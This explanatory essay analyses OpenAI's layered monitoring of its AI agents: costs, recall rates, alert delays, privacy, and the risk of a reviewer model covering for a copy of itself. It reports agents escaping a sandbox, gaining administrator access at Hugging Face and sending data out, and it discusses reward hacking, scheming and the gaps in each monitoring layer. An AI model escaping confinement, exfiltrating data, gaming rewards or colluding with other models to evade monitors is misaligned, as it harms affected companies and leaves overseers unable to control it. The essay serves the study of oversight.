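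The total is about 238,000 units, or 2.4% of the cost of producing the transcripts. Having the reviewer read all 10 million would cost 30%. The reviewer still accounts for most of the layered version's cost, and 71% of what it reads is the random sample, so measuring the probes' mistakes costs more than following up their flags.

OpenAI's monitoring actually used much more compute, at least when the company announced the expanded monitoring in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the company's figure of "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". (Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its parameters.) Constantin called this a fifth of the machine, which would be true only if OpenAI monitored all its computing. If the monitored work took up 40% of the company's computing, for example, monitoring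 would add 8% to the total. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share it monitors. It said that the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

The 20% computing overhead of monitoring seems acceptable for models that can break into other companies, but it would be harder to justify for a small model that can't. The pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident delayed OpenAI by about two weeks. If the processors had stood idle, that would have wasted as much computing as a 20% overhead uses in ten weeks. They were probably doing something else, so the comparison somewhat overstates the case for monitoring, but it leaves out the damage to Hugging Face and the much longer delay to OpenAI's largest run.

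### How much the system catches

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to find the system's weaknesses. The system flagged 91.4% of the recorded incidents at some level of severity, including 79.6% that it flagged as urgent.

These percentages fit a set of 93 incidents. If that is the right number, the system flagged 74 as urgent and 11 at a lower level, and missed eight. With so few incidents, the true rate of urgent flags could plausibly be from 70% to 87%. A real incident flagged at a lower level may also sit in a queue for days.

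The share of incidents flagged as urgent depended heavily on the reviewer model. It was 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% across three models. A developer that chose the lowest-flagging model over the highest to save money could lose about three-quarters of its urgent alerts, even with the rest of the system unchanged.

Recorded incidents are also a favourable test for a monitor, as METR's labelled transcripts were, because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can include failures that have never happened, but only those that somebody could imagine. Audits of current traffic come closest to the failures that matter, though they find few failures for the effort involved.

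Every layer can also drop a real failure. Suppose the probes catch 90% of failures, the reviewer recognises 90% of those it receives, and the two investigating layers each keep 95%. If the errors are independent, only 73% of failures reach a person. The random sample adds less than half a percentage point. The recall of one layer is therefore an upper limit on the recall of the whole chain, and the most useful figure a company could publish is the share of planted failures that reach a person.

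In a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox. If those 30 minutes are counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, the alert would have come about 76 hours before data first left Hugging Face's server. This is much more specific than OpenAI's August claim of more than a day's warning, but it has the same weakness, because the engineers already knew about the incident.

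### From an alert to a stopped run

The alert can take up to 30 minutes, and responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a run could continue for about an hour after it goes wrong. Stopping the July agents within an hour would have kept them from gaining administrator-level access at Hugging Face, which took them about half a day.

An hour is too long to wait when a single step can cause harm. The long-running model needed an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, but publishing its results afterwards would have taken moments. Preventing that requires a check before each action, which must be quick and rarely wrong because it delays every action. Probes are the obvious candidates because they produce a score while the model is still writing.

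OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats monitoring as one of several defences, alongside aligning the model, confining it to a sandbox and blocking dangerous actions. The other defences limit what can happen before a monitor detects a problem. They also make a monitor's alerts easier to interpret. For example, if an agent isn't permitted to use the internet, any internet use is suspicious.

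### Who gets to read the transcripts

Employees put confidential work, and sometimes personal matters, into their conversations with a coding agent. The March monitor read all of these conversations but passed only suspicious ones to people. It raised about 1,000 alerts in 10 million conversations, so the chance that a colleague would read any particular one was about 1 in 10,000. This is much better for privacy than having staff read a random 5%.

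The October design keeps most of this advantage, because the random sample goes to a model first. Its extra layers should also spare people from reading many false alarms. But an automated investigation that follows a case into other records will open conversations that nobody had flagged, and it is hard to audit the reviewer's mistakes without people reading some ordinary transcripts. These concerns are more serious when the monitoring covers customers, and OpenAI's October account includes safeguards on outside use of its Astra models. A company can reasonably tell its employees that it monitors their work tools, but a hospital or law firm that uses the same model has its own duty to keep patient or client information confidential.

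### A model judging its own kind

A common objection to the March system was that OpenAI used its newest model to watch agents built on much the same model. If such a model started to scheme, it might not report a copy of itself. Even an honest reviewer could share the agent's mistakes, such as mistaking a real system for a simulation.

OpenAI's staff accept that this is a concern and say they need to measure it. They still use the strongest models because, they argue, the misbehaviour they see is mostly an obsession with finishing the task, or with appearing to finish it. An agent like that has no wider plan for a reviewer to join. They also run several monitors, including older models, over every transcript.

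The gap between 20.4% and 79.6% gives this argument some force, since replacing a good reviewer with a weaker independent one could mean missing many more failures. But a weak independent reviewer is still useful beside a strong one. Suppose the strong reviewer does not report some kind of failure, and an older model catches only 20% of cases. If the failure appears in ten transcripts and the older model's misses are independent, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one. However, older models are not always cheaper to run, and small models trained on a large one's outputs may have inherited its faults.

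Probes are independent in a different way. A probe is a list of weights with no goals or opinion of the agent, and the agent can't persuade it by explaining its actions, as it might persuade a reader. This matters because, in one incident, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once the model's reasoning was hidden from the monitor. However, a probe learns from labelled examples, and if a language model labels them, that model's blind spots can end up in the probe.

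Reviewers also depend on readable reasoning, and probes help with this weakness too. The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported signs that models are becoming harder to monitor, and in its research on sandbagging, probes trained to detect deception performed well. If reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on probes, which will need retraining as training changes what the model's activations mean.

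The developer also has to keep the probes' scores out of the reward. In its October account, OpenAI treats avoiding such incentives as part of the design.

### Monitoring training, and what other companies do

OpenAI returned to the subject on 3 December 2026 and separated monitoring training from monitoring models in internal use. It presented both as ways to understand behaviour and reserved fixed tests for known risks. It also discussed how well fixed tests predict real behaviour, and the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

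The separation makes sense because developers need to respond differently to flags in each setting. An agent in training may try thousands of reward hacks in a day, so paging someone about each would be pointless. Developers instead need to know which tasks the flags come from and whether they are becoming more common. When an agent in internal use tries to reach a system it has no permission for, a single flag may justify waking someone up. The Hugging Face agents fell between the two settings because they were in an evaluation, where cheating is routine, but had access to real systems.

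Anthropic has built some of the same components. The monitor it added after its own models' break-ins ends the task automatically, which is faster than paging someone and waiting for a response, though a false alarm destroys the run. Anthropic has also published how often its monitors flag planted examples of attacks, which is better evidence than OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports in March. It has not published how many of those examples pass the later filters and reach a person.

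Google DeepMind is harder to compare because in early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been the only companies that had published anything about how they review their own models' transcripts after the fact. Even these two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic reports a share of monitored completions and OpenAI reports a number of alerts among conversations. The figures don't show which company's models misbehave more or which company is better at noticing misbehavior.
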